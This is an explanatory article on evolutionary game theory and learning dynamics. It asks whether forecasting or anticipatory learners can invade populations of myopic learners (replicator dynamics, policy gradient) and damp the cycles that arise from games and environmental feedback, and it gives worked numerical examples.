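# Can agents with foresight invade a population of myopic learners, and do they calm its cycles?

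## What are myopic learners, and why do populations of them cycle?

A myopic learner is an agent that changes its behaviour according to current payoffs only, without predicting future ones. Examples include an animal population in which animals whose behaviour gets them more food leave more offspring, people who copy whichever neighbour is doing best, and many standard algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. When payoffs don't change, myopia does little harm, because the learner drifts towards the behaviour with the highest payoff and stays there.

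Many learners together can cycle when their behaviour changes the conditions they are all learning from. In the usual example, fishing, boats crowd in while fish are plentiful, the stock collapses, the boats leave, the fish recover, and the boats return, so neither the number of boats nor the stock settles.

An agent has foresight if it uses a prediction when it chooses or updates its behaviour. Suppose a few such agents enter a myopic population that cycles. We can ask whether they do well enough to become more common (selection), and whether they make the swings shrink or stop (damping). The two answers can differ. Forecasters might profit from the swings and leave them as large as before, or they might reduce the swings in a way that lowers their own payoffs and benefits everyone else. To study either question, we start with the myopic population and the equation that most of the theory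 uses to describe it.

### Payoffs, shares and invasion

Evolutionary game theory describes large populations whose members meet in random pairs and play a game. A strategy is what a member does, such as cooperating or defecting, and a payoff is what the strategy earns. A type is how a member decides what to do, myopically or with foresight, so two agents of different types may follow the same strategy at a given time. The theory tracks population shares, the fractions of members that follow each strategy.

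Taylor and Jonker wrote down the standard rule for how shares move in 1978. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − φ)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, πᵢ is its current payoff and φ is the average payoff. With two strategies, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂).

*An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) introduces the rule with a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator earns 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector; a defector earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. If half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.5 on average, defectors earn 3, and the population average is 2.25. The cooperators' share then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.375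 per unit of time, so after a tenth of a time unit it has fallen from 50% to about 46%, and the average payoff has fallen to about 2.17. No one makes a mistake by the standard of current payoffs, yet the decline continues until no one cooperates and everyone earns 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if all cooperated.

The same equation gives a test for invasion, which is the growth of a strategy or type from a small share of a population that others already occupy. One defector among 99 cooperators earns 4.96 against an average of 2.99, so defection spreads exponentially at a rate of about 2. In a population that cycles, a newcomer's advantage changes sign as conditions change, so a single comparison is not enough. Invasion depends on the average advantage over a full cycle, so a newcomer can lose ground for half of each cycle and still invade.

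### Reinforcement learners are myopic in the same sense

The replicator equation can also describe how a single agent learns. The population shares then become the probabilities in the agent's policy, which is the reinforcement learning word for a strategy. This works because playing against a random member of a population in which 30% play rock is equivalent to playing against one agent that picks rock with probability 0.3. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) uses this equivalence to connect evolutionary game theory and reinforcement learning.

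Do actual learning algorithms behave like it? Policy gradient is the obvious one to check, since so much of deep reinforcement learning rests on it. The algorithm nudges the parameters of the policy in whichever direction would raise expected payoff fastest, given how everything stands at that moment. In the usual version the agent keeps one number per action, the logit, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, wrote out the update for the simplest case, in which there is only one situation and the agent sees the payoff of every action:

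change in the logit of action a = η π(a) [u(a) − ū]

where η is the learning rate, π(a) the probability of the action, u(a) its current payoff and ū the policy's average payoff. Apart from the learning rate, the right-hand side is the replicator equation's. The difference lies in what it moves. Replicator dynamics moves probabilities and policy gradient moves logits, and translating back to probabilities brings in a further factor of π(a).

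Suppose there are two actions, and the first has probability p and currently earns d more than the second. Replicator dynamics raises p at a rate of p(1 − p)d, and policy gradient (with the learning rate set to 1) raises it at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)²d. Both always move p in the same direction, so policy gradient is myopic in exactly the same sense as replicator dynamics. But policy gradient is slower, moving at half the speed when p is 0.5 and about one-fiftieth of the speed when p is 0.01.

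Hennes and colleagues show how this sluggishness can hurt a learner in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the gap between the learner's total payoff and that of the best single action in hindsight. Policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they added a third action that always forfeits the round, regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, a rule that multiplies the weights of actions with higher payoffs by larger factors, had nearly constant regret throughout.

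Hedge is identical to replicator dynamics in discrete steps. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) includes a proof that the path of a simpler rule, cross learning, converges to the replicator's path in a two-player game as the learning rate goes to zero.

None of these rules predicts how other agents will change. Machine-learning papers call policy gradient "naive" in games because, as Bouteiller and colleagues explain, the gradient does not account for the other agent's learning. In tasks with many steps, a reinforcement learner does look ahead in one respect, because it maximises a discounted sum of future rewards. But it values those rewards as though every other agent will keep behaving as it does now.

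An agent might try to make that prediction in several ways. A forecaster predicts the state of the environment, such as next year's fish stock, and compares the payoffs it expects in that state. To do this, it must observe the environment and how it is changing. An agent that extrapolates the payoffs themselves needs less information. If it knows what each action earned last week and this week, it can continue the trend without knowing the cause. A learning-aware agent predicts how other agents will learn. For example, the algorithm LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) computes a naive opponent's next learning step and takes it into account when choosing its own. This requires a model of the opponent's payoffs and learning rule.

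Predicting the environment, the payoffs and other agents' learning need not all have the same effect on a population. In *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments*, Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) study agents that forecast the environment, and they expect that forecasting other agents' strategies may well have different effects.

### Cycles that come from the game itself

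In some games, myopic learners cycle even with no environment involved. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. When rock is common, paper scores highest and spreads. Scissors then spread as paper declines, and then rock returns. The only mixed resting point is one third of each, and a population that starts anywhere else never reaches it.

Rock's payoff is the share of scissors minus the share of paper, and the other two payoffs follow the same pattern. Each share therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the three payoffs always add up to zero. The population's average payoff is also zero. Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average, so the sum of the three logarithms never changes, and neither does the product of the three shares. That product is 1/27, or about 0.037, at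 the centre and smaller everywhere else. A population that starts with a product of 0.03 stays among the states with that product, which form a closed loop around the centre.

Real learners take steps of finite size, which turns the closed orbits into an outward spiral. In a population of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, the payoffs are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. A step of size 0.5 multiplies the shares by 0.95, 1.15 and 0.90, which gives 47.5%, 34.5% and 18%. The product of the shares drops from 0.0300 to 0.0295. It has to drop, because three positive multipliers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless all three are equal. Each step follows the tangent to the current loop and so lands on a slightly wider one. The population spirals towards the edge, where each strategy in turn comes close to dying out.

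This also happens in games other than rock-paper-scissors. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) points out that discrete learning rules only approximate the continuous motion, so arguments from conserved quantities no longer hold. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes earlier proofs that multiplicative weights, another name for Hedge, drifts to the boundary in zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) even when a fully mixed equilibrium exists. It adds a stronger result for almost all such games. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet the assumptions of that theorem, but the shrinking product shows the drift in the one-population version.

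In zero-sum games, the time average of replicator dynamics converges to equilibrium even though the population itself keeps moving, as *Preference graphs* (2025) notes. But Hennes and colleagues found that the time average of policy gradient misses the equilibrium in a lopsided version of rock-paper-scissors, which is also zero-sum. In results about damping, a claim that learners "converge" in a game like this may mean only that their time average does, while the population oscillates as much as ever.

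Many games have no cycles. In a congestion game, for example, the delay on a road or server depends only on how many agents use it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that learners who take only improving steps in such a game must eventually stop, because each step moves a single shared quantity in the same direction and that quantity cannot improve forever. They may still stop at a bad outcome.

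### Cycles that run through an environment

The prisoner's dilemma above doesn't cycle either, because the population moves to universal defection and stays there. Weitz and colleagues asked what happens if defection degrades the environment, and a degraded environment gives cooperation the higher payoff. In an eco-evolutionary game like this one, the players' strategies change the environment, and the environment changes their payoffs.

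They let n stand for the state of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). At n = 1 the players face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. At n = 0 they face the same numbers with the two strategies swapped, so that cooperation wins. In between, the payoffs are a weighted mix of the two. Cooperators restore the environment and defectors degrade it:

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

where x is the share of cooperators and θ is how fast they restore relative to how fast defectors degrade. A full turn goes like this. In a depleted environment cooperators earn more and take over. They restore the environment, and then defection pays and spreads. Defectors run the environment down again, and cooperation becomes worthwhile once more.

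With the mirror-image payoffs, the system has a conserved quantity, just as rock-paper-scissors does, and it runs on closed loops whose size depends on where it started. Other payoffs break the tie. Write R for what a cooperator earns against a cooperator, S for a cooperator against a defector, T for a defector against a cooperator and P for a defector against a defector, with a subscript 0 or 1 for the state of the environment. Given that cooperation wins at n = 0 and defection at n = 1, the swings grow when

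(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀)

and die away to a steady mix when the inequality runs the other way. Weitz and colleagues simulated a case of each. With ratios of 0.5 and 0.17 the oscillation grew, and with 0.33 and 0.63 it died out.

Growing oscillations approach a heteroclinic cycle rather than levelling off at a fixed size. This cycle is a path linking the four extreme states (all cooperators or none, in a replete or depleted environment), and the system spends longer near each state on every round. This pattern is called the oscillating tragedy of the commons. Varying the relative speed of environment and behaviour a hundredfold did not change which outcome occurred.

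That last result turned out to be a special feature of the model. In it, n changes only because of what the players do. Fish breed and pollutants decay whatever anyone's strategy is. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, gave the environment dynamics of its own. In their simplest version

dn/dt = ε(x − n)

where x is now the share of a low-impact strategy. The environment drifts towards the state that the present mix of strategies would sustain, and ε sets how fast it does so relative to the speed at which strategies change. They found that four incentives, together with this speed, sort out what can happen. R, S, T and P keep their meaning, with low impact in the place of cooperation and high impact in the place of defection.

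| Incentive | Situation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| To lead a gold rush | Rich environment, everyone else on low impact | T₁ − R₁ |
| To follow a gold rush | Rich environment, everyone else already on high impact | P₁ − S₁ |
| To lead an environmental movement | Poor environment, everyone else on high impact | S₀ − P₀ |
| To follow an environmental movement | Poor environment, everyone else already on low impact | R₀ − T₀ |

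Suppose it pays to lead in both directions. Cycles then require that both incentives to follow are positive too, that

(P₁ − S₁)(R₀ − T₀) > (T₁ − R₁)(S₀ − P₀)

and that ε lies below a critical value. Put in words, joining a change that is already under way has to pay better, taken together, than starting one, and the environment has to respond slowly. The inequality is the one from 2016, rearranged. The speed limit is new.

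Intuitively, a change reinforces itself when following pays, so the population overshoots. A slow environment then delays the correction. Cycles can also occur when one of the incentives to lead is negative, but then they may coexist with a state in which a single strategy takes over permanently. The earlier model is a limiting case in which every part of the environment flips at exactly the same tipping point. The environment's speed doesn't matter in that case, but it does if the tipping points differ at all.

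Without any delay, the cycles disappear. In *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, Chen, Zhang and Li (2026) make the environment depend only on the current share of cooperators. Strategy and environment then reduce to one equation with one variable, and a single variable moving along a line under a fixed rule cannot cycle. Their model has steady states and jumps between them as the payoffs change, but it does not oscillate.

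The fishing boats do not cycle in the simplest model, the textbook version that Tilman and colleagues wrote down. In it, a harvester's profit depends on its own effort and the size of the stock. Other boats' effort today affects that profit only later, by changing the stock. Following therefore pays exactly as much as leading, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and no environment speed produces a cycle. If harvesting is profitable at the stock left by low-effort fishing but loses money at the stock left by high-effort fishing, the fleet settles into a stable mix of low and high effort.

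The model sits on the border of the region with cycles, so a small addition of the right kind can produce them. A price that falls as the catch rises does not, because it affects every harvester alike. But oscillations can appear if a method becomes more efficient as more boats adopt it, because harvesters then do better by following others than by moving first. Myopia and a depletable resource are therefore not enough to produce cycles; harvesters also need some reason to follow the crowd.

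The same paper argues that grasses and legumes are good candidates for such cycles. Legumes fix nitrogen, some of which slowly leaks into the soil, and grasses then do better without fixing any themselves. An established species also usually spreads more easily than a first individual gains a foothold. The argument is based on plausibility, and no measured oscillation supports it.

Another of their cases is a 2017 psychology model by Rand and colleagues, in which the two competing strategies are ways of deciding, one automatic and easy, the other deliberate and effortful. Deliberation takes more effort when few others practise it, which gives agents an incentive to do what others do. The two ways of deciding then rise and fall in turn, which suggests that adding more thoughtful agents to a population can cause cycles as well as calm them.

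### A worked example

The 2021 study by Tilman and colleagues, who wanted to know whether forecasters can invade, uses a game from this family that serves well as a running example. There is a low-impact strategy L and a high-impact strategy H, z is the share of L, and the payoffs at the two extremes of the environment are these:

| | Against L, n = 0 | Against H, n = 0 | Against L, n = 1 | Against H, n = 1 |
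|---|---|---|---|---|
| L earns | R₀ = 5 | S₀ = 2 | R₁ = 0 | S₁ = 0 |
| H earns | T₀ = 0 | P₀ = 0 | T₁ = 2 | P₁ = 4 |

For values of n in between, the payoffs mix in proportion. L then earns (1 − n)(2 + 3z) on average and H earns n(4 − 2z), so L's advantage, the payoff gap g, is

g = 2 + 3z − 6n − nz

L pays when n is low and H pays when n is high. (The caption under the paper's plot of the cycle has this the wrong way round; the payoffs leave no doubt.) The environment speed is 0.3, which completes the system:

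dz/dt = z(1 − z)g

dn/dt = 0.3(z − n)

The incentive to lead a gold rush is 2, and the incentive to follow one is 4. For an environmental movement, they are 2 and 5. The inequality holds because the product of the incentives to follow (4 × 5 = 20) is greater than the product of the incentives to lead (2 × 2 = 4).

Setting g to zero gives the environmental state at which L and H earn the same. The overshoot arises because this state depends on the share of the population playing each strategy. An evenly split population switches direction at n = 0.54. If 90% play L, L keeps its advantage until n rises above 0.68, and if only 10% play L, H keeps its advantage until n falls below 0.38. Each majority therefore lasts longer than a mixed population would, and the environment has a long way to return by the time the majority breaks up.

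Both rates of change are zero at z = n = 0.56, where the two strategies earn about 1.62 each, so a population placed exactly there would stay. Linear approximations of the two equations at that point show what happens to a population placed nearby. A small rise in z makes z increase at a rate of 0.60 times the rise and n increase at 0.30 times the rise. A small rise in n makes z decrease at 1.62 times the rise and n decrease at 0.30 times the rise.

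The outcome depends on two combinations of these four numbers, the trace and the determinant. The trace is the sum of the two self-effects, 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The determinant is 0.60 × (−0.30) + 1.62 × 0.30, which is also about 0.30. Because both are positive, disturbances grow, and because the determinant is larger than a quarter of the trace squared, they spiral outward. The eigenvalues are 0.15 ± 0.53i, so one turn takes about 12 units of time, during which a small disturbance grows nearly sixfold.

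The oscillation can't grow forever, since z and n stay between 0 and 1. In simulations by Tilman and colleagues, the population approaches a limit cycle, a closed path to which it returns after small disturbances. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a disturbance moves the population onto another loop. While it cycles, the myopic population earns less on average over the long run than it could in a steady environment.

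The incentive to follow sustains the cycle, because it contributes the entire 0.60 in the trace. In the simple harvesting model the corresponding entry is zero, so the trace is negative and the fleet settles at equilibrium. The 0.30 subtracted from the 0.60 is the speed of the environment, so an environment slightly more than twice as fast would stabilize this population even if its learners stayed just as myopic.

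Even then, a finite population would still fluctuate. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, show in a related model that random births and deaths keep the numbers fluctuating around a stable resting point, with a variance proportional to the environment's carrying capacity. Some fluctuation can therefore remain even when the cycle itself is completely damped. At the original environment speed, a change in how all the agents decide would have to lower the trace by more than 0.30 to bring the population to rest.

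## Does a learner that anticipates payoffs earn more than one that does not?

A single newcomer to a large population has almost no effect on anyone's payoffs, which rise and fall whatever it does. This is the easiest setting in which to compare a learner that anticipates payoffs with one that doesn't, because both can face exactly the same sequence of payoffs. The comparison helps answer whether agents with foresight can invade, but not whether they calm the population's cycles, because a single newcomer has too little influence on the payoffs to do that.

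### How a myopic learner falls behind

There is a second way to write replicator dynamics, which makes the learner's delay easy to see. Each action i has a score zᵢ, the running total of its payoffs so far, and the scores set the probabilities just as the logits do in policy gradient (the softmax formula):

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ,  xᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the current payoff of action i. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose payoffs are sin t and −sin t. Action 1 is better for the first half of each cycle and action 2 for the second half. The score of action 1 rises while its payoff is positive, so the score peaks just as the payoff turns negative. The learner therefore prefers action 1 most strongly just when it should switch to action 2.

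The myopic learner's preferences lag the payoffs by a quarter of a cycle. Under the standard rule, its total reward over any period equals the change in log Σ exp(zᵢ), where zᵢ is its score for action i. The scores return to their starting values after a full cycle, so the learner earns exactly zero over that cycle, the same as it would average by choosing at random. A learner that always took the better action would average 2/π, or about 0.64.

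A learner earns less when its payoff information arrives later. In *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025) ran replicator dynamics on a smoothed version of the same payoffs, which lags behind the payoffs themselves. The learner's average reward fell to about −0.106.

### Extrapolating the payoff

Anticipatory replicator dynamics replaces the current payoff with an extrapolated one. The learner first keeps a smoothed payoff q, which follows the real payoff p at a speed λ:

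dq/dt = λ(p − q)

When p is rising, q trails below it, and the gap between them shows how fast p is rising. The learner takes λ(p − q) as its estimate of the trend and projects it a time γ ahead:

p̂ = p + γλ(p − q)

It then adds p̂ to its scores where the standard rule adds p. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) explain in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that for large λ the trend term approximates the payoff's true rate of change, so p̂ approximates the payoff a time γ from now.

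Suppose a payoff climbs steadily by 0.2 per unit of time, and both parameters are 1. Once q settles, it stays 0.2 below p. The learner adds 0.2 to p, which gives exactly the payoff one time unit later. For the sine wave, with the same parameters, the extrapolated payoff runs only 0.32 time units ahead of the real one and swings 1.58 times as widely. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) calls the extrapolated payoff a "myopic prediction", meaning a short-range one, but it still counts as foresight in the sense used here.

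The same rule has another form, predictive replicator dynamics. The learner keeps the ordinary running total and adds a bonus m to each action's score:

z = (running total of p) + m,  dm/dt = γλp − λm

The two forms are equivalent under m = γq if they start from matching values. The predictive form shows that the rule is simple, since it only requires giving a payoff received s time units ago a weight of 1 + γλ exp(−λs). With γ = λ = 1, the newest payoff has weight 2, a payoff from one time unit ago has weight 1.37, and much older payoffs have weights close to 1. A learner that gives some extra weight to recent payoffs is therefore already anticipating.

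Machine-learning researchers call the discrete-time relatives of this rule optimistic algorithms. With suitable step sizes, Toonsi and Shamma's version adds the latest change in payoff to the latest payoff. *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) shows that when an algorithm guesses the next gradient before acting, good guesses tighten the bound on its regret. According to *Optimistic Learning for Communication Networks* (Iosifidis, Mhaisen and Leith, 2025), the bound over T rounds stays constant if the predictions are accurate and grows with the square root of T, as it does for an ordinary learner, if they are all wrong. But a regret bound only limits how far a learner can fall short of the best fixed action. In the sine example the best fixed action earns zero, so the standard rule satisfies its guarantee while earning nothing.

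### What prediction adds

Abdelraouf and Shamma compare the learners' total rewards directly. They first consider a learner that predicts perfectly, in the limited sense that its bonus m equals the current payoff p. If it starts from the same scores as a standard learner, its total reward is at least as high at every later time, whatever path the payoffs take.

At any moment the scores of the two learners differ by exactly p. With two actions, this bonus favours whichever action currently pays more, so the predicting learner chooses that action more often than the other learner does and always earns at least as much. The argument carries over to any number of actions because softmax is the gradient of a convex function. A learner that really knew the current payoffs could simply take the best action, and Abdelraouf and Shamma treat this case as an ideal for comparison.

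For real predictors they derive a formula for payoffs that follow a sine wave. The scores then follow a sine wave too, and two numbers describe it: the gain a, which is the size of the swings in the scores relative to those in the payoffs, and the lag φ, which is how far the scores trail behind, as an angle. The long-run average reward is

J = T(a) cos φ

where T(a) increases with the gain. For the payoffs sin t and −sin t, T(a) is the average of sin τ · tanh(a sin τ) over a cycle. The standard rule has a lag of 90°, whose cosine is zero. With γ = λ = 1 the anticipatory rule has a gain of 1.58 and a lag of 72°, so its average reward is 0.517 × 0.316, or about 0.16.

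| Learner | Gain | Lag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 90° | 0 |
| Standard, with a higher learning rate | 1.58 | 90° | 0 |
| Anticipatory (γ = λ = 1) | 1.58 | 72° | 0.16 |
| Lag of the anticipatory rule, gain of the standard one | 1.00 | 72° | 0.13 |
| Perfect prediction of the current payoff | 1.41 | 45° | 0.35 |
| Always the better action | – | – | 0.64 |

The formula assumes that the scores swing around zero. If a learner starts with zero scores just as action 1 begins to yield a payoff, that action gets a permanent head start, and the anticipatory learner's average payoff drops to about 0.12.

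The advantage also depends on the speed of the cycle. Anticipation shortens the lag by at most γ time units, which is a small part of a slow cycle, and the smoothed payoff changes too slowly to track a fast one. The average reward falls to about 0.06 if the cycle is ten times as long, and to about 0.005 if it is a tenth as long. At a period of 12 time units, roughly that of the low-impact and high-impact game near its resting point, the average reward would be about 0.19.

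### From sine waves to every payoff path

The main theorem covers any payoff path, not just sine waves, and any stopping time. It shows that anticipatory replicator dynamics earns at least as much in total as the standard rule, provided that both learners face the same payoffs and start with all scores at zero, and that the bonus m also starts at zero. Abdelraouf and Shamma use optimal control theory to find the worst path for the anticipatory learner. On that path, all actions have equal payoffs at every moment, and the two learners tie.

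That argument takes for granted that a worst path exists. A more direct one does not. Let z be the standard learner's scores, L(z) = log Σ exp(zᵢ) and k = γλ. The anticipatory learner's lead in total reward is then

L(z + m)/(1 + k) + k L(z − m/k)/(1 + k) − L(z)

plus a sum that accumulates at the rate

λ/(1 + k) × m · [x(z + m) − x(z − m/k)]

where x(·) is the softmax of the scores in brackets. The first expression cannot be negative, because L is convex and z is the weighted average of z + m and z − m/k. The second cannot be negative either, because adding a multiple of m to the scores shifts probability towards the actions with the larger bonuses. This works for any starting scores that the two learners share, which matters for invasion: a newcomer that appears in mid-cycle will usually start from the residents' current mix of behaviour and not from an even one.

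The theorem is about total payoffs, so the anticipatory learner can still earn less than the myopic one for a while. In the sine example, this happens for an eighth of a cycle after each reversal, while the learner's bonus still favours the action that has just lost its payoff advantage.

### Better timing or stronger reactions?

Part of the extra payoff comes from larger swings in the scores rather than from timing. In the table, shortening the lag while holding the gain at 1 yields 0.13, and the larger swings add about 0.03. A larger gain has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Alone, it earns the standard learner nothing here, because a lag of 90° cancels its effect, but it raises the payoff once the lag is shorter.

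In another of Abdelraouf and Shamma's comparisons, the learner with a predictor earns more only because it reacts more strongly. They add a predictor to exponential replicator dynamics, a version of the standard rule in which old payoffs gradually fade from the scores, and prove that the rule earns at least as much with the predictor as without it on every payoff path. But with the settings they use, the predictor exactly doubles every score and leaves the lag unchanged. In the sine example, this raises the average reward from about 0.22 to 0.35.

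Differences in learning speed can easily distort experiments that compare learning algorithms. In *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026) paired an ordinary no-regret learner with one that has a stronger guarantee, in a coordination game where each player prefers a different outcome. The ordinary learner averaged 0.70 per turn and the other 0.36. But the algorithm with the stronger guarantee was in effect learning at about half the speed, and when they corrected for this, the averages were 0.53 and 0.55. Experiments that test whether foresight raises earnings should therefore match the learners' speeds first.

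A more serious problem is that the standard rule is a weak baseline on the sine example. The forgetful rule earns 0.22, more than the anticipatory rule's 0.16. Abdelraouf and Shamma also ran Smith dynamics, in which agents switch to better-paying actions at a rate proportional to the current difference in payoff, and it averaged 0.33. Both rules are myopic, but they lag less than the standard rule because they don't retain the whole past. The theorem shows only that adding anticipation to replicator dynamics never lowers its earnings, not that learners with foresight earn more than myopic ones.

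Those quicker myopic rules can do worse in other settings. When one action has a payoff of sin t and the other a constant 0.5, Smith dynamics averages 0.453, less than the 0.5 it would get by always taking the constant action. The standard rule learns to take the constant action, and so does the anticipatory rule, whose total payoff can't be lower than the standard rule's. Anticipation therefore provides some of the benefit of reacting quickly while keeping the long-run guarantee.

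### What follows for selection

Suppose the residents follow standard replicator dynamics, payoffs swing as in the example, and types spread in proportion to what they earn. A rare anticipatory type then earns 0.16 more than the residents per unit of time, or about 1.03 more per cycle, so its share grows by a factor of about 2.8 each cycle. The newcomers gain this advantage without changing the cycle, but it applies only while they are rare. Abdelraouf and Shamma leave open whether anything similar holds when learners affect one another's payoffs.

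The calculation also assumes that predicting doesn't reduce a learner's payoff and that both types receive the same accurate payoff signal. Accuracy matters more to the anticipatory learner because extrapolation magnifies rapid fluctuations. When both parameters are 1, p̂ reproduces slow changes at their true size but doubles the fastest ones. The theorem applies when the fluctuations are part of the payoff. If they are measurement errors, the anticipatory learner responds to trends that don't exist and isn't guaranteed to earn more than the myopic one.

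The prediction must also suit the kind of change, even when the change is perfectly regular. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on two tasks that alternated every ten steps and had opposite correct answers. A network that received the time as an input, coded as sine and cosine waves, approached the lowest possible error after about 250 samples. According to earlier results they cite, methods that keep updating on recent data without knowing which task they face did no better than chance. The network also did poorly on the alternating tasks when time was coded as powers of t, the coding that worked best on a task that drifted steadily.

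Once payoffs stop changing and one action has the higher payoff, the anticipatory learner behaves like a standard learner with a head start of γ time units. Its lead levels off because both learners end up choosing the better action nearly all the time. With a constant payoff difference of 1, an even start and both parameters at 1, the total lead approaches about 0.24, less than a quarter of what the anticipatory learner gains in a single cycle of the sine example.

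If payoffs settle at a mixed equilibrium, where all the actions in use earn the same, anticipating them brings no further advantage, and anticipatory learners would earn less than myopic ones if forecasting lowered their payoffs even slightly. Anticipatory learners might themselves cause payoffs to settle once they are common, but not in every game. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) prove in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* that no rule in this family can stabilise certain mixed equilibria.

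## Can an agent that forecasts the environment invade a myopic population?

The anticipatory learner in the previous section was a single newcomer that did not change anyone else's payoffs. If forecasters spread, however, they eventually change the environment they are forecasting. Tilman and colleagues modeled this using the game with a low-impact strategy L and a high-impact strategy H, with a payoff penalty for forecasting. In their simulations, forecasters often spread despite the penalty, and the cycle shrinks for everyone. But the forecasters do not take over, and in the main version of the model they cannot grow from an arbitrarily small share.

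### How a forecaster chooses

A forecaster in the model starts from the current state of the environment, n, and continues its present trend in a straight line. For a time t ahead, it predicts

n̂(t) = n + t · dn/dt

The forecaster assumes that the current mix of strategies will last. It works out what each strategy would earn at every future time and takes a weighted average, with weights

ω(t) = r exp(−rt)

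where r is the discount rate. The weights add up to 1 for any r, so a lower discount rate moves weight from the near future to the distant future without changing the total. On average the forecaster looks 1/r ahead, which is 6.7 time units for r = 0.15 and 20 for r = 0.05, the two values in the main simulations.

A myopic agent compares the strategies by L's current payoff advantage, g. Because payoffs depend linearly on n, the forecaster's weighted average has an exact form, and it compares the strategies by

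g + (1/r) · (dn/dt) · (∂g/∂n)

The extra term is the rate of environmental change divided by the discount rate, times how much the gap changes per unit of n. Adding it is the same as computing the gap for an environment that has already reached n + (dn/dt)/r. When the environment isn't changing, the term is zero and forecasters choose exactly as myopic agents do.

In the running example, suppose 80% of the population plays L and n is 0.6. L earns 1.76 and H earns 1.44, so myopic agents are still switching to L. But n is rising at 0.06 per unit of time. With r = 0.15, a forecaster evaluates the payoffs at n = 1.0, where L would earn 2.4 less than H, so the forecaster switches to H while L still earns more.

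This is a crude forecast. If nobody changed strategy, the environment would level off at 0.8, and the weighted average of that path would be 0.73 instead of 1.0. With r = 0.05, the forecaster evaluates the payoffs at n = 1.8, outside the possible range. A lower discount rate therefore makes forecasters react more strongly to a trend without making their predictions more accurate.

Even so, Tilman and colleagues found that forecasters with lower discount rates were more likely to invade. They attribute this to constant updating, because a forecaster may be badly wrong about the distant future, but its forecast reverses as soon as the trend does. Forecasters with a high discount rate behave almost like myopic agents, which puts them at a disadvantage.

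The forecast also needs little information. *Actionable forecasting as a determinant of function in noisy biological systems* (Vilar and Saiz, 2024) develops a general theory of adaptation in which organisms can track a moving optimum using only its current value and rate of change. A forecaster in this model uses the same two kinds of information about the environment.

### How forecasters and myopic agents compete

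With two types and two strategies, there are four kinds of agent. They meet in random pairs, and one may copy the other:

- When two myopic agents with different strategies meet, they compare current payoffs.
- When two forecasters with different strategies meet, they compare forecast payoffs.
- When a forecaster meets a myopic agent, they compare current payoffs, and the forecaster's is reduced by the forecasting cost C. An agent that switches adopts both the strategy and the type of the other.

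The third rule does not count payoffs that forecasters only expect. A forecaster always does worse by exactly C than a myopic agent playing the same strategy. It can do better than a myopic agent only if that agent is playing the strategy with the lower current payoff.

Write w for the forecasters' share of the population, a for the fraction of forecasters who play L, and b for the fraction of myopic agents who do. With π_L and π_H for the current payoffs, forecasters earn aπ_L + (1 − a)π_H − C on average, and myopic agents earn bπ_L + (1 − b)π_H. Subtracting one from the other gives the forecasters' advantage, and their share changes at the rate

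dw/dt = s w(1 − w) [(a − b)(π_L − π_H) − C]

where s is how fast agents switch types relative to how fast they switch strategies. If L is ahead by 1, and 55% of forecasters but only 50% of myopic agents play it, the forecasters' advantage is 0.05 minus the cost.

The bracket changes sign during a cycle, because the myopic agents catch up and the better strategy changes. To find out which type gains over a whole cycle, we can follow the log-odds of being a forecaster, ln(w/(1 − w)), which change at a rate of exactly s times the bracket. Over a cycle these changes add up, so forecasters become more common if and only if

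cycle average of (a − b)(π_L − π_H) > C

To invade, forecasters need to play the currently better strategy more often than myopic agents do, by enough to make up for the payoff they give up to forecast. They can do this by switching strategies before the myopic agents do, even if their forecasts are poor by other standards.

### The simulated invasions

Each simulation began with a purely myopic population that had settled into its limit cycle. Tilman and colleagues then introduced a small group of forecasters with the same mix of L and H as the residents.

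One simulation used the payoffs of the running example with r = 0.15, C = 0.005 and s = 0.1, and started with one forecaster in every 70 agents. The cost C is only about 0.3% of the payoff at the resting point. The forecasters' share grew, the environment's swings shrank, and the average payoffs of both types rose to about what a population of forecasters would earn.

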